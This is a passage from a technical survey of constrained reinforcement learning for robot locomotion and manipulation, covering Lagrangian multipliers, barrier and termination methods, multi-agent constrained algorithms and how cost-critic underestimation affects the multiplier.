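A walking controller rewarded only for following speed and direction commands tends to move violently or clumsily, so engineers add penalties for high torque, jerky motor commands, slipping feet and knocks to the body. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) list earlier controllers with 6 to 14 reward terms and say that tuning the weights often takes several months. The weights affect one another and have no physical meaning, whereas a motor's maximum torque has a unit, and software can often read it from the robot's description file.

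A simulated quadruped that earns reward for moving forward with little torque illustrates the difference. At first it bumped its body, slipped, and did not trot. Fixing these faults with penalties took nine rounds of training. The weight on body contact went from 1 to 100 to 10,000, and the weight on slipping went up to 10,000 and back to 1,000 because the robot had slowed down. The gait penalty that produced a trot also made the feet slip slightly more. With constraints, training took three rounds, one for each fault. The gait constraint also increased slipping, from 0.05 to 0.09 meters per second, but slipping stayed below its limit of 0.1. The thresholds worked at the first attempt, but they might not for an engineer who knows the robot less well.

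Constraints also transferred better between robots than reward terms did. Kim and colleagues tuned two controllers for the quadruped Raibo, one with constraints and one with twelve reward terms. They then used the same settings to train controllers for ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy, adjusting only the torque weight for its mass. The constrained version followed commands about as well as on Raibo, but the version with only rewards did much worse because the sizes of its penalties had changed with the robot.

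### Learning on the machine

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, reversed the usual problem by minimizing a cost, such as power, while keeping the reward above a minimum. The multiplier weights the reward and rises when the reward is below that minimum. The base algorithm is maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), an off-policy method that trains the actor to imitate its own better sampled actions.

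Bohez and colleagues also made the multiplier depend on the state. A limit on average speed allows a robot to alternate between standing and sprinting. A network that outputs a separate λ for each state can raise the weight on speed wherever the robot is too slow. They tested this on a simulated Minitaur, a small quadruped with eight motors, on rough ground with realistic sensor noise and delays. When the minimum speed was 0.5 meters per second, a single multiplier made the robot swing between too slow and too fast before it settled. The state-dependent multiplier kept the speed closer to the target and used slightly less power.

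The state-dependent version also compared well with fixed penalty weights, which were spaced about a factor of three apart, much more closely than in the RCPO experiments. At target speeds from 0.2 to 0.5 meters per second, a fixed weight of 0.001 gave reasonable speeds, but its power penalty was 47% to 97% higher than the state-dependent version's. At 0.1 meters per second, the fixed weight had the lower penalty, but the robot was slightly too slow.

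The quadruped was tested only in simulation, and the hardware test used a Sawyer arm. The arm had to move a cube in its gripper around obstacles to a random point while keeping the cube visible to a camera 95% of the time. At first, nearly all the weight was on visibility. The critic's estimate of visibility reached its bound after about 200 training steps, and reaching performance stopped improving after about 2,500. By then, reaching had about 80% of the weight, and the arm had learned to go around the obstacles and turn its wrist so that the cube faced the camera. The learning curve plots the critic's estimates, which are weaker evidence about visibility than a count of camera frames would be.

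In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), Ha, Xu and colleagues trained a real Minitaur from scratch, with no simulated data. They used SAC-Lagrangian to limit the body's tilt to 15 degrees of pitch and 30 degrees of roll. The constraint value at each step is the distance to the pitch limit or the roll limit, whichever is smaller. Formally, the expected margin must be nonnegative at every step, but each policy has a single tilt multiplier that responds to the average margin over many steps. The multiplier therefore discourages tilting but doesn't cap the number of falls. For example, a step with 5 degrees of pitch and no roll has a margin of 10, and one with 45 degrees of pitch has a margin of −30, so three steps like the first can offset one like the second.

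Two other components kept the training going. A scheduler chose whether the robot practiced walking forward or backward, depending on which direction led to the center of the training area. After a fall, a hand-written controller took more than 12 seconds to stand the robot up.

| Surface | Policies learned | Training | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor, 5 × 2 m | forward and backward | 1.5 hours, about 60,000 steps per policy | 0, 0 and 2 in three runs |
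| Soft mattress | forward and backward | 5.5 hours, 200,000 steps | 20 to 30 |
| Doormats with crevices | forward and backward | 4.5 hours, 150,000 steps | 20 to 30 |

An earlier system by Haarnoja and colleagues needed 2 hours, 160,000 steps and more than a hundred manual resets to learn a single policy on flat ground. Ha and colleagues attribute the extra resets on the mattress and doormats mainly to the smaller training area.

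The robot needed almost no manual resets on the flat floor, but this is little evidence of the multiplier's effect, because the scheduler and the stand-up controller would have prevented most resets without it. The evidence on falls comes from simulation, with five seeds. The simulated robot fell more than 100 times while learning to walk using SAC without a safety term, and about 40 times with the learned multiplier. A fixed penalty weight of 1 led to even fewer falls, but a weight of 100 made the robot so cautious that it earned much less reward. Finding the right fixed weight takes several training runs, each with its own falls, which is hard to justify on a real robot. The learned multiplier is a good choice there because it works in the first run, even though it does somewhat worse than the best fixed weight.

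### PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero

Most later work trains in simulation and then copies the policy to the robot. Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, compared several algorithms for this purpose on a simulated ANYmal C. The joints had to stay below 6 radians per second, and the cost limit was zero for most of the algorithms. These are the results of the best settings found for each one:

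| Algorithm | How it treats the limit | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 24.96 | 533.44 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | multiplier | 23.68 | 0.99 |
| P3O | fixed penalty on the excess | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| N-P3O | the same, with rescaled advantages | 24.13 | 0.49 |
| N-IPO | logarithmic barrier | 24.67 | 1.33 |
| CRPO | reduces cost when over the limit, otherwise increases reward | 22.28 | 0.96 |
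| FOCOPS | multiplier, fixed at 0.1 | 22.65 | 15.82 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed more than 99% of the violations and lost about 5% of the reward, similar to the other algorithms. But it took five attempts to tune, while N-P3O worked on the first attempt with a penalty weight of 1. In PPO-Lagrangian's first attempt, the robot earned a reward of only 1.69 and almost never violated the limit, so it probably barely walked. Lee and colleagues keep the multiplier positive by passing it through a smooth function called softplus. The multiplier's initial value after softplus was about 0.69 in the failed attempt and about 0.24 in the best one.

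A limit of zero puts PPO-Lagrangian at a disadvantage. Costs can't be negative, so the average cost can never fall below the limit, and the dual update can raise λ but never lower it. Lee and colleagues point out this steady increase. In two of the five attempts they switched the dual update off, which turned the algorithm into PPO with a fixed penalty. The experiment is good evidence for using a fixed penalty when the goal is no violations at all, but it is weaker evidence about tasks with a positive limit, where λ can come down again.

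They also found that when violations are rare, an ordinary cost critic often predicts a negative future cost, which is impossible. Forcing its output to be positive reduced violations in a torque-limited task from 0.28 to 0.05 per episode, with almost no loss of reward. The conference version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), covers three robot models.

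### Barriers and terminations

Kim and colleagues rejected Lagrangian methods because they are sensitive to settings such as the initial multiplier and often train unstably. They also rejected CPO, whose computing time grows with the number of constraints, since their controller had eleven. They chose a logarithmic barrier instead, which changes the objective to

J_R + Σ log(d_k − J_Ck) / t,

with one term for each constraint k. The slope of each term is 1/(t(d − J_C)), and it acts as the price of cost. At t = 100, the price is 0.1 when 0.1 units of the limit remain and 1 when only 0.01 remains. It depends on the policy's current distance from the limit, whereas λ also depends on past violations.

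The logarithm is undefined when the cost is over the limit, as it usually is for an untrained policy. Kim and colleagues therefore loosen the limit temporarily to J_C + αd, with α = 0.02. If the real limit is 1 and the cost is 5, the temporary limit is 5.02. When the cost falls to 4.9, the temporary limit falls to 4.92. With t = 100, the penalty weight stays at 1/(100 × 0.02) = 0.5 during this phase, while a learned multiplier would keep rising until the cost met the limit. If a weight of 0.5 is too low, the policy can get stuck above the limit. This may be what happened when they raised either t or α tenfold, which cuts the weight tenfold. In both cases, unwanted body motion ended at about 0.45 meters per second, against a limit of 0.35.

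With the original t and α, controllers for seven simulated robots, weighing from 11 to 135 kg, met all their limits. The barrier penalizes cost even below the limit, so the policies usually stayed some distance from their limits. A P3O policy, which incurs no penalty below the limit, ended right at some of its limits and earned slightly less reward. Kim and colleagues didn't run a Lagrangian algorithm for comparison.

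Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, wanted something simpler still. Constrained algorithms usually need cost critics and extra terms in the policy's loss, and Lagrangian versions can be unstable as well. In their method, constraints as terminations, a violation reduces all future reward, as if the episode might end at that moment. For each constraint, the termination probability is

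p_max × (current violation / largest recent violation).

The algorithm uses the highest of these probabilities. For example, if a joint exceeds its torque limit by 4 units when the largest recent excess is 10 and p_max is 0.25, the probability is 0.25 × 4/10 = 0.1. The agent then keeps 90% of its reward from that step on. The simulated robot continues walking, so it can learn to recover. Rewards can't be negative, because the agent would then benefit from losing them. p_max is 1 for base contact, knee contact, and excessive foot forces, and rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for all other constraints.

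This requires changing only a few lines of PPO code, even with more than 60 constraint terms. In simulation on flat ground, across four seeds, at least one joint exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for N-P3O, and the reward was 15% higher. When any violation was certain to end the reward, the robot earned nothing. However, p_max isn't a cost limit, so a designer who can accept violations in 1% of steps has to try values of p_max and measure the result, as with an ordinary penalty weight.

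*ECO* (2026) treats humanoid walking as an energy-constrained problem. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) argues that energy competes with speed and stability in the objective whether it is handled by a penalty or a constraint. It instead uses the natural dynamics of walking to guide the motion, but still includes an effort penalty.

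### PPO-EAL and the return of the multiplier

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, went back to a learned multiplier and added a quadratic penalty. They consider the ordinary dual update prone to oscillation and the PID multiplier hard to tune. With φ = J_C − d, their objective for one constraint is

J_R − λφ − (β/2) max(0, φ)².

Each extra unit of cost above the limit then adds λ + βφ to the penalty. ALGD, the algorithm with a diffusion actor, uses the same penalty above the limit but applies it to each action separately.

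Ding and colleagues prove that, near the correct multiplier, a large enough β gives the same solutions as the original constrained problem, but the theorem doesn't quite cover the algorithm they ran. In their experiments, β is only as large as the multiplier's learning rate, and they describe it as a mild regularizer. The policy update in their paper also squares the predicted change in cost instead of the excess over the limit.

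A second version, PPO-EAL-m, adds k_d times the latest change in cost to every update of λ. Because λ accumulates these changes, they add up to k_d times the total change in cost since training began, as long as λ stays above zero. The addition therefore acts as a proportional term, which Stooke and colleagues had used against oscillation. Ding and colleagues instead call it momentum and compare it to a derivative term.

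The largest simulated test also used ANYmal C, but with small positive limits on how often each joint could leave its range. Each cell gives the approximate percentage of samples in violation.

| Algorithm | Position, limit 1% | Speed, limit 0.1% | Torque, limit 0.005% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8.3 | 0.40 | 0.014 | 27.19 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.78 | 0.076 | 0.0043 | 27.07 |
| P3O | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.0013 | 25.65 |
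| PPO-EAL | 0.72 | 0.094 | 0.0042 | 27.54 |
| PPO-EAL-m | 0.84 | 0.081 | 0.0036 | 27.59 |

PPO-Lagrangian met all three limits, and its reward was within 2% of the best. That gap is uncertain because the table shows results from only one random seed. Ding and colleagues repeated their own algorithms with five seeds, but not PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-EAL fully met the limits only with the seed in the table, and PPO-EAL-m did so with two of the five.

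In a simulated reaching task with a Franka arm, PPO-Lagrangian met the limits but earned a reward of only 18.66, compared with 33.69 for PPO-EAL-m. Unconstrained PPO earned about the same, 18.47, so the low reward may have had little to do with the Lagrange multiplier.

### Limits on the machine

None of these groups put a policy trained with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian on a robot. Penalty methods had been used on real robots by 2020. In *Guided Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), Gangapurwala, Mitchell and Havoutis trained a quadruped with a constrained form of PPO. Kim and colleagues class this method as a variant of P3O and note that it still needed hand-set cost weights and a generator of reference movements. Three later studies give measurements that can be compared with the limits set in training.

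| Robot | Method | Limit in training | Measured on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raibo (Kim and colleagues) | barrier | joint angle, speed and torque each out of range in at most 2.5% of readings | 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2% |
| ANYmal with wheels (Lee and colleagues) | fixed penalty (N-P3O) | no joint speed above 6 rad/s and no torque above 75 Nm | two short speed violations and no torque violation while crossing a block |
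| Arm assembling gears (Ding and colleagues) | multiplier and quadratic penalty (PPO-EAL) | contact force above 15 N in less than 0.2% of samples | average peak force of 28.7 N |

The Raibo result is the best evidence that a limit on the average can carry over from simulation to a real robot. It covers about 25 minutes of outdoor walking on a hiking route and a campus route. The joints left their angle and speed ranges less often than in simulation, and exceeded their torque range slightly more often. The sensors couldn't directly measure violations of the other eight constraints, such as the one on slipping. Brief lapses also add up, since 0.1% of the readings would be about 1,800 readings of excessive joint speed if the robot recorded all 12 joints at its control rate of 100 Hz.

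Lee and colleagues allowed for such lapses by training with limits tighter than the hardware limits of about 8 radians per second and 100 Nm. A policy could then break a training limit without necessarily exceeding the hardware limit. They compared N-P3O with PPO trained with penalties for the same quantities. When the robot crossed a 20 cm block, the N-P3O policy slowed down before stepping off, while the PPO policy sped up and violated the limits much more often. In other tests, both policies violated the speed and torque limits to varying degrees.

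Chane-Sane and colleagues ran their policy on a real Solo-12 quadruped, which climbed stairs, a steep slope and a high platform. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot's position, and the computer looked up the surrounding terrain on a known map. They measured the 0.5% rate of torque violations in simulation.

The gear task is the only one of these recent hardware tests in which the method learned a multiplier. An arm had to place a gear on a shaft, turn it until the teeth engaged, and push it down. PPO-EAL succeeded in 80% of 20 tests and unconstrained PPO in 30%. In successful attempts, the average peak force was 53.4 N for PPO, 28.7 N for PPO-EAL and 21.5 N for PPO-EAL-m. All three averages exceed the 15 N limit, but the limit allowed brief peaks, so the PPO-EAL policies may have met it. Checking this would require knowing the share of time the force on the real arm was above 15 N.

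When the shaft was outside the area used in training, PPO failed all 20 tests, while PPO-EAL succeeded in about 80%. Limiting force helped the arm, perhaps because a policy that pushes gently can search for the right position without jamming the gear. The hardware tests didn't include PPO-Lagrangian or PPO with a fixed penalty on force, either of which might have done as well.

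## 2021 to 2026: several agents under shared or separate limits

When several agents act together, one can exceed its cost limit without changing its own behavior, because its costs also depend on what the others do. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) formalized this as a constrained Markov game in which all agents earn the same team reward but each has its own costs and limits. An agent's cost at any step depends only on the state and its own action, but the others affect its later costs by changing the state. For example, a car that runs a red light may hit no one but cause traffic that creates hazards soon afterward.

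Most algorithms for such teams use centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the critics can use information about the whole team, and afterward each agent chooses its actions using only its own observations.

### One iteration of MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO is PPO for teams, with a critic that sees the global state. MAPPO-Lagrangian, which Gu and colleagues introduced, adds costs and trains the agents one after another:

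1. All agents act together with their current policies and record a batch of steps (16,000 in the experiments).
2. One reward critic, which sees the global state, supplies a reward advantage for each joint action of the team.
3. Each agent has a critic for each of its costs, which supplies a cost advantage for that agent's own actions.
4. The algorithm draws a random order of agents.
5. The first agent subtracts its cost advantages from the team's reward advantage, weighting each by its own multiplier. It then makes five passes over the batch with PPO's clipped objective.
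6. After each pass, the agent's multipliers rise or fall according to its cost critics' estimate of the violation.
7. The algorithm multiplies the team's reward advantage by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the first agent's recorded action. The second agent trains on this corrected advantage, and the process continues through the order.
8. All the critics train on the batch.

Suppose a joint action has a reward advantage of 5, and the first agent has just halved the probability of its part. The second agent's update then uses an advantage of 2.5, which gives less weight to a combination that the first agent now chooses less often. The procedure relies on the fact that the team's advantage exactly equals the sum of each agent's advantage given the actions of the agents before it in the order. The cost advantages are not corrected this way, so they remain accurate only if every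 agent's policy changes little in one iteration.

### Multipliers that restart at zero

In step 6, each pass changes the multiplier λ by

α[(1 − γ)(V_C − d) + Δ],

where V_C is the average predicted discounted cost and Δ estimates how much this iteration's changes to the policy have altered the cost. The first term is roughly the excess cost per step, and Δ should be near zero until the policy has moved. The learning rate α was 0.001.

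The published pseudocode sets λ to zero whenever an agent's turn begins. If an agent incurs a cost of 1 on 30% of steps and the limit allows 10%, each pass raises λ by 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, ignoring Δ, so the fifth pass uses a λ of only 0.0008. If λ instead carried over between turns, it would rise by 0.001 per iteration and reach 0.5 after 500 iterations, or 8 million steps.

A larger learning rate would not fully solve the problem. With restarts, λ depends only on the current violation and disappears when the violation does, like a PID multiplier with only a proportional term. At α = 1, five passes give a λ of about five times the excess, so if the task requires a λ of 0.5, the agent must keep exceeding its limit by about 0.1 per step to sustain it.

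A worse problem is that the pseudocode computes the penalized advantage once, before the five passes, while λ is still zero. If the code did the same, cost would never influence the actor. The experiments did reduce cost, so the code presumably works differently. Gu and colleagues also list a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78, which may be the starting value of λ. If λ restarted at 0.78 in every iteration, it would be almost a fixed penalty. If it started there once and carried over, the algorithm would use an ordinary, slow dual update.

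The restarts also matter for later comparisons, because the MAPPO-Lagrangian baseline in *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) resets the multipliers at each agent's turn, as in the pseudocode.

### MACPO's guarantee

The companion algorithm, MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimization), extends CPO to teams. It also updates agents in a random order, but each agent takes a CPO step. Gu and colleagues prove that an idealized version never lowers the team's return and keeps every agent within its limits at every iteration. The proof requires exact advantages, a feasible starting policy, and a cap on how far each policy moves in every state. The practical version lacks this guarantee because it estimates the advantages, caps only the average movement, and uses CPO's linear and quadratic approximations. The bound used in the proof is also very loose, as CPO's is. With γ = 0.99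 and a largest cost advantage of 1, it multiplies the policy's movement by 39,600. The movement allowed in the MuJoCo experiments, 0.0065, would permit a single agent's update to raise a cost by 257, while the limits on the main tasks were between 0.2 and 5. No such theorem covers MAPPO-Lagrangian's clipped updates.

### Robots divided among agents

The standard tests split one simulated robot among several agents. In Ant 2×4, two agents control four joints each, and in Ant 4×2, four agents control two each. In the original tasks, the ant incurs a cost of 1 at every step when it is within 1.8 meters of a wall or has toppled over, and HalfCheetah incurs the same cost when it is near a moving bomb.

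Gu and colleagues published their results as curves over five seeds. Both constrained algorithms quickly brought costs close to zero, while the unconstrained ones largely violated the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it also earned more than unconstrained MAPPO. That last gain may come from updating agents in sequence, which MAPPO-Lagrangian does and MAPPO does not, rather than from the constraint. HAPPO is a fairer comparison because it is unconstrained but also updates agents in sequence, and neither constrained algorithm exceeded its reward on any task.

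Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, give numbers for a later set of tasks in which cost accrues while the robot exceeds a speed threshold. These are averages across the tasks, with three seeds each:

| Algorithm | Return early in training | Best return within the limit | Highest cost | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1023 | 866 | 855 | 525.34 |
| HAPPO | 1124 | 1023 | 792 | 536.05 |
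| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 881 | 1593 | 2 | 1.54 |
| MACPO | 622 | 738 | 79 | 6.94 |
| Co2PO | 1221 | 1709 | 231 | 12.30 |

Over the first million steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian earned 14% less reward than MAPPO and 22% less than HAPPO, but nearly eliminated the cost. The unconstrained algorithms score poorly in the third column because it includes only checkpoints that met the limit, which excludes their fastest policies.

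MAPPO-Lagrangian may have kept costs lower than necessary. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) ran SafePO's versions of both constrained algorithms with a cost limit of 25. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

| Robot | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 1M steps | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 10M steps | MACPO, 1M steps | MACPO, 10M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
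| Ant 2×4 | 439, 0.1 | 1580, 1.4 | 268, 0.2 | 798, 10.5 |
| Ant 4×2 | 562, 0.3 | 1866, 0.1 | 374, 0.3 | 1287, 23.6 |
| HalfCheetah 2×3 | 791, 0.2 | 1141, 0.0 | 207, 0.0 | 1374, 22.0 |

At 1 million steps, costs were low mostly because the robots had barely learned to move. At 10 million, MAPPO-Lagrangian still left nearly all of its limit unused, and on HalfCheetah it earned 17% less than MACPO. A working dual update should have lowered λ and let the robot run faster, but λ may have fallen too slowly. Under the 2021 settings, with a limit of 25 and zero cost, λ would fall by at most 0.001 × 5 × 0.01 × 25 = 0.00125 per iteration. Falling from 0.78 to zero would then take at least 624 iterations, or 10 million steps. SafePO's settings may differ, so this is only a guess.

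MAPPO-Lagrangian's conservative behavior is an advantage when the limits are much tighter. With limits of 0.2, 1 and 5 on the same three robots, it met all three after 10 million steps, while MACPO met only the limit of 5.

These tasks are a weak test of separate limits. All the agents belong to one body and incur the same cost at the same time, so separate multipliers with the same limit receive nearly the same signal. Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge that they did not test costs charged to individual agents.

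They also tested StarCraft battles, where each unit is an agent and the team's losses count against every agent. After 5 million steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian met 8 of 12 nonzero casualty limits and MACPO met 5. With a limit of zero casualties, MAPPO-Lagrangian succeeded on one map and MACPO on none. These limits are probably harder to learn than speed limits because losing a unit is rarer and less reversible than briefly going too fast.

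### Who should slow down?

When one limit covers the whole team, at least one agent has to give up reward to meet it. Suppose two delivery robots share a limit of 30 unsafe steps per episode. Robot A works in a crowded aisle and robot B in a nearly empty one.

| Robot | Fast: deliveries, unsafe steps | Slow: deliveries, unsafe steps | Deliveries lost per unsafe step avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 50 | 8, 10 | 0.1 |
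| B | 12, 10 | 8, 5 | 0.8 |

If both robots drive fast, they make 24 deliveries with 60 unsafe steps. The best solution is for A to slow down and B to stay fast, which gives 20 deliveries and 20 unsafe steps. Any shared λ between 0.1 and 0.8 produces this result, because A loses fewer deliveries than B for each unsafe step avoided. The two robots can therefore behave differently under a single team multiplier.

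However, each robot has to learn its own effect on the total. If A is still trying both speeds equally often, its choices move the team's cost 20 above or below the average, while B's choice changes it by only 5. If B sees only the total, it needs about 128 episodes at each speed before the difference of 5 is twice its standard error. Until then, B may slow down because of accidents that A caused. If both robots end up slow, the team makes only 16 deliveries.

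A shared λ also can't enforce separate limits. Suppose A is sturdy and may have 50 unsafe steps, while B carries glass and may have only 5. A should now drive fast and B slowly, which requires a λ below 0.1 for A and above 0.8 for B.

Agents with different goals can also share a multiplier. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, consider buildings that each minimize their own energy bill but must together keep the voltage at a common grid connection within bounds. A coordinator sends every building the same multipliers during training. The usual penalty controls only the average violation, so Tabas et al. replace it with a penalty of 1 − δ when the violation reaches a threshold and −δ when it does not. Meeting this constraint keeps the probability of such violations, weighted toward earlier steps, at or below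 δ.

### Dividing the team's cost

SafeDiSTL keeps one multiplier but penalizes each agent according to its influence on the violation. Zheng and colleagues motivate this with the example of three robots carrying one payload past an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the others keep moving forward, but penalizing all three equally can deadlock them.

The team incurs a cost only when a violation exceeds the worst so far in the episode. If the payload overlaps an obstacle by 2, then 1, then 5 units, the costs are 2, 0 and 3, which add up to the worst overlap. The algorithm then differentiates the episode's safety margin through the simulator to measure how strongly each agent's action affected it. If the three sensitivities at a step are 6, 1 and 1 and the team's cost is 2, the agents' costs are 4.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which still average 2. The dual update uses the original team cost,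 so dividing the cost affects the actors but not the measured violation.

With one obstacle, six training seeds and 500 test episodes per seed, the results were:

| Algorithm | Reached the goal | Avoided contact | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided contact more often than unconstrained MAPPO but did not complete more deliveries safely. In a traffic task, the two constrained baselines, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, reduced congestion violations about as much as SafeDiSTL did, but they completed 42.5% and 47.6% as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 71.4% for SafeDiSTL.

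Dividing the cost may not account for the whole improvement. The MAPPO-Lagrangian baseline resets its multipliers, and the baselines incur cost at every unsafe step, not only when a violation is the worst so far. SafeDiSTL's advantage also nearly vanished with three obstacles, where it completed 3.5% of deliveries safely, compared with 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The method needs sensitivities from the simulator, which are hard to obtain when objects collide. It also measures only the size of an agent's influence, so a robot steering away from an obstacle can be assigned as much cost as one steering toward it.

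### When agents randomize separately

Even perfect credit assignment does not restore the zero duality gap that single-agent CMDPs have. Suppose two robots carry a beam, and their average cost must not exceed 25. If both move fast, the reward is 10 and the cost is 50. If both move slowly, the reward is 4 and the cost is 0. If their speeds differ, the beam twists, giving a reward of 0 and a cost of 25.

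If both robots could see the same coin flip, they could move fast together in half the episodes and slowly together in the rest, for an average reward of 7 at a cost of 25. If each flips its own coin, their speeds differ half the time and the average reward drops to 3.5. The best independent policies within the limit always move slowly, for a reward of 4.

A shared λ doesn't resolve this, because both robots get a higher penalized reward by moving fast when λ is below 0.12 and by moving slowly when it is above. As in the single-agent example, if the dual updates continue, the robots can alternate between the two speeds and average a reward of 7, with the changing λ acting as the shared coin. But the final policies alone have either a cost of 50 or a reward of 4.

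Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a nonzero duality gap can occur when agents choose their actions independently. Their bound on a primal-dual algorithm's constraint violations includes a term of twice the gap, which more training does not remove. They also construct one problem where the primal-dual algorithm always produces infeasible policies while an alternative without multipliers finds the best one, and another where the primal-dual algorithm does better. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that the gap is zero under conditions that include a convex set of joint policies. Policies that use shared randomness form such a set, but independent policies generally don't.

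Agents can also coordinate by communicating during execution. In Co2PO, each agent predicts whether it will soon incur a cost. If the predicted risk is high enough, it posts a summary of its state, its intention and a signal about whether it will yield. Other agents can read this message before acting. On the velocity tasks, Co2PO's best return within the limit was 7% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, but its cost peaked at 231 during training, compared with 2 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Patel and Truong consider the early violations a deliberate trade for faster learning.

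## 2022 to 2026: how errors in the cost critic reach the multiplier

Every algorithm described so far depends on a cost critic, and since 2022 several groups have compared these critics' predictions with the costs their policies actually incur. The predictions are often too low. When they are, λ can fall because the predicted cost is within the limit, while the agent's actual cost exceeds the limit for much of training.

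### A prediction compared with a fixed number

If a reward critic overrates every action by 10, the actor's choices stay the same, because only the differences between actions matter. SAC-Lagrangian uses the cost critic to train the actor and also to update the multiplier λ, which rises when the critic's average prediction exceeds the limit. If the critic overrates the cost of every action by 10 and this keeps the average above the limit, λ keeps rising even though no action is more dangerous than before.

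*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the instability of off-policy Lagrangian methods to this difference. It argues that reward estimates remain useful as long as they rank actions correctly. That claim is slightly too strong, because a Lagrangian actor trades reward against λ times cost, so the sizes of the gaps between reward estimates also matter.

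With γ = 0.99, the usual limit of 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 corresponds to a discounted cost of about 2.5. Suppose a policy's true discounted cost is 3.0, or 30 unsafe steps per episode, but the critic predicts 2.2. The dual update then lowers the multiplier λ by 0.3η, where η is the step size, when it should raise it by 0.5η. If λ starts at 0.5 and η is 0.01, a hundred such updates bring λ to 0.2, when it should have reached 1.0.

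As λ falls, the policy takes more risks, until the critic predicts a cost of 2.5 and λ settles. If the prediction is still 0.8 too low, the true cost is then 3.3, or 33 unsafe steps per episode. A constant error in the critic therefore has the same effect as changing the limit.

Wu and colleagues warn that even a slight error in the predicted cost can make the multiplier completely wrong. This is true for a policy that never changes, since λ would go to zero or to infinity depending on whether the predicted cost was below or above the limit. But when the policy responds to λ, a small error shifts the final cost by a small amount. An update moves λ in the wrong direction only if the limit lies between the true cost and the predicted one.

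The figure of 2.5 also assumes that unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode. The discounted cost from the first state is about 22 if all 25 come at the very start, and about 0.001 if they all come at the very end. Averaging the predictions over every state in the episode removes most of this dependence, because a late unsafe step raises the correct prediction for all the states shortly before it. The average is then 2.5, as it should be, when the 25 steps come at the end, but still only 0.3 when they come at the start, because so few states precede them. An agent whose unsafe steps come early could therefore be well over its limit even with a perfectly accurate critic.

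### Why the predictions are too low

Random errors in a cost critic don't average out, because the actor favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions have the same true cost and the critic's error on each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The lower of the two errors is −1 in three of the four possible cases and +1 in the fourth, so its average is −0.5. With ten actions, the average is almost −1.

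A Lagrangian actor's objective also includes reward, which weakens this effect when λ is small. If the reward critic makes independent errors of the same size on the same two actions, the average cost error of the chosen action is 0 at λ = 0, −0.25 at λ = 0.5 and −0.5 at λ = 2. Underestimation is therefore worst when λ is high, which is when reducing cost matters most.

Temporal-difference learning then spreads each underestimate to earlier states, and the errors accumulate. At γ = 0.99, an average error of −0.008 per step adds up to −0.8, the full error in the example above.

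A critic can also underestimate costs when they are rare, because its training data contain few accidents. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tracked this error in several off-policy algorithms on Safety Gym navigation tasks, where most steps have zero cost. Early in training, the critics underestimated the cost while the agents exceeded their cost limit. Li and colleagues concluded that on tasks with rare costs, this bias is a bigger obstacle than how the agent explores.

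To measure the error, researchers pause training, run the current policy for many episodes, and compare the average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. Wu and colleagues did this for SAC-Lagrangian, using 100 episodes per measurement. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the algorithm did poorly at meeting the limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, used 1,000 episodes and found consistent underestimation in CPO and in the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian. Both algorithms are on-policy, so reusing old data can't be the only cause of underestimation, though it probably makes the problem worse.

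### The multiplier and the actor

A critic that underestimates cost can lower λ through the dual update and mislead the actor about which actions are dangerous. Setting λ from the measured costs of whole episodes, as RCPO did in 2018, prevents only the first problem.

A multiplier updated from measured cost can compensate for a critic that underestimates every cost by the same factor, but not for one that predicts the same cost for a safe action and a dangerous one. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle by a safe route with a cost of 0 or a faster route with a cost of 5, and the critic predicts 1 for both. The robot takes the faster route. Its measured cost is over the limit, so the multiplier λ rises, but a higher λ penalizes both routes equally and the robot keeps taking the faster one. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a one-step problem like this, in which λ grows without bound and the policy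 stays unsafe.

PPO-Lagrangian's actor is partly protected from errors in the cost critic, unlike the off-policy actors, because its cost advantages include the costs the agent actually incurred over the next steps.

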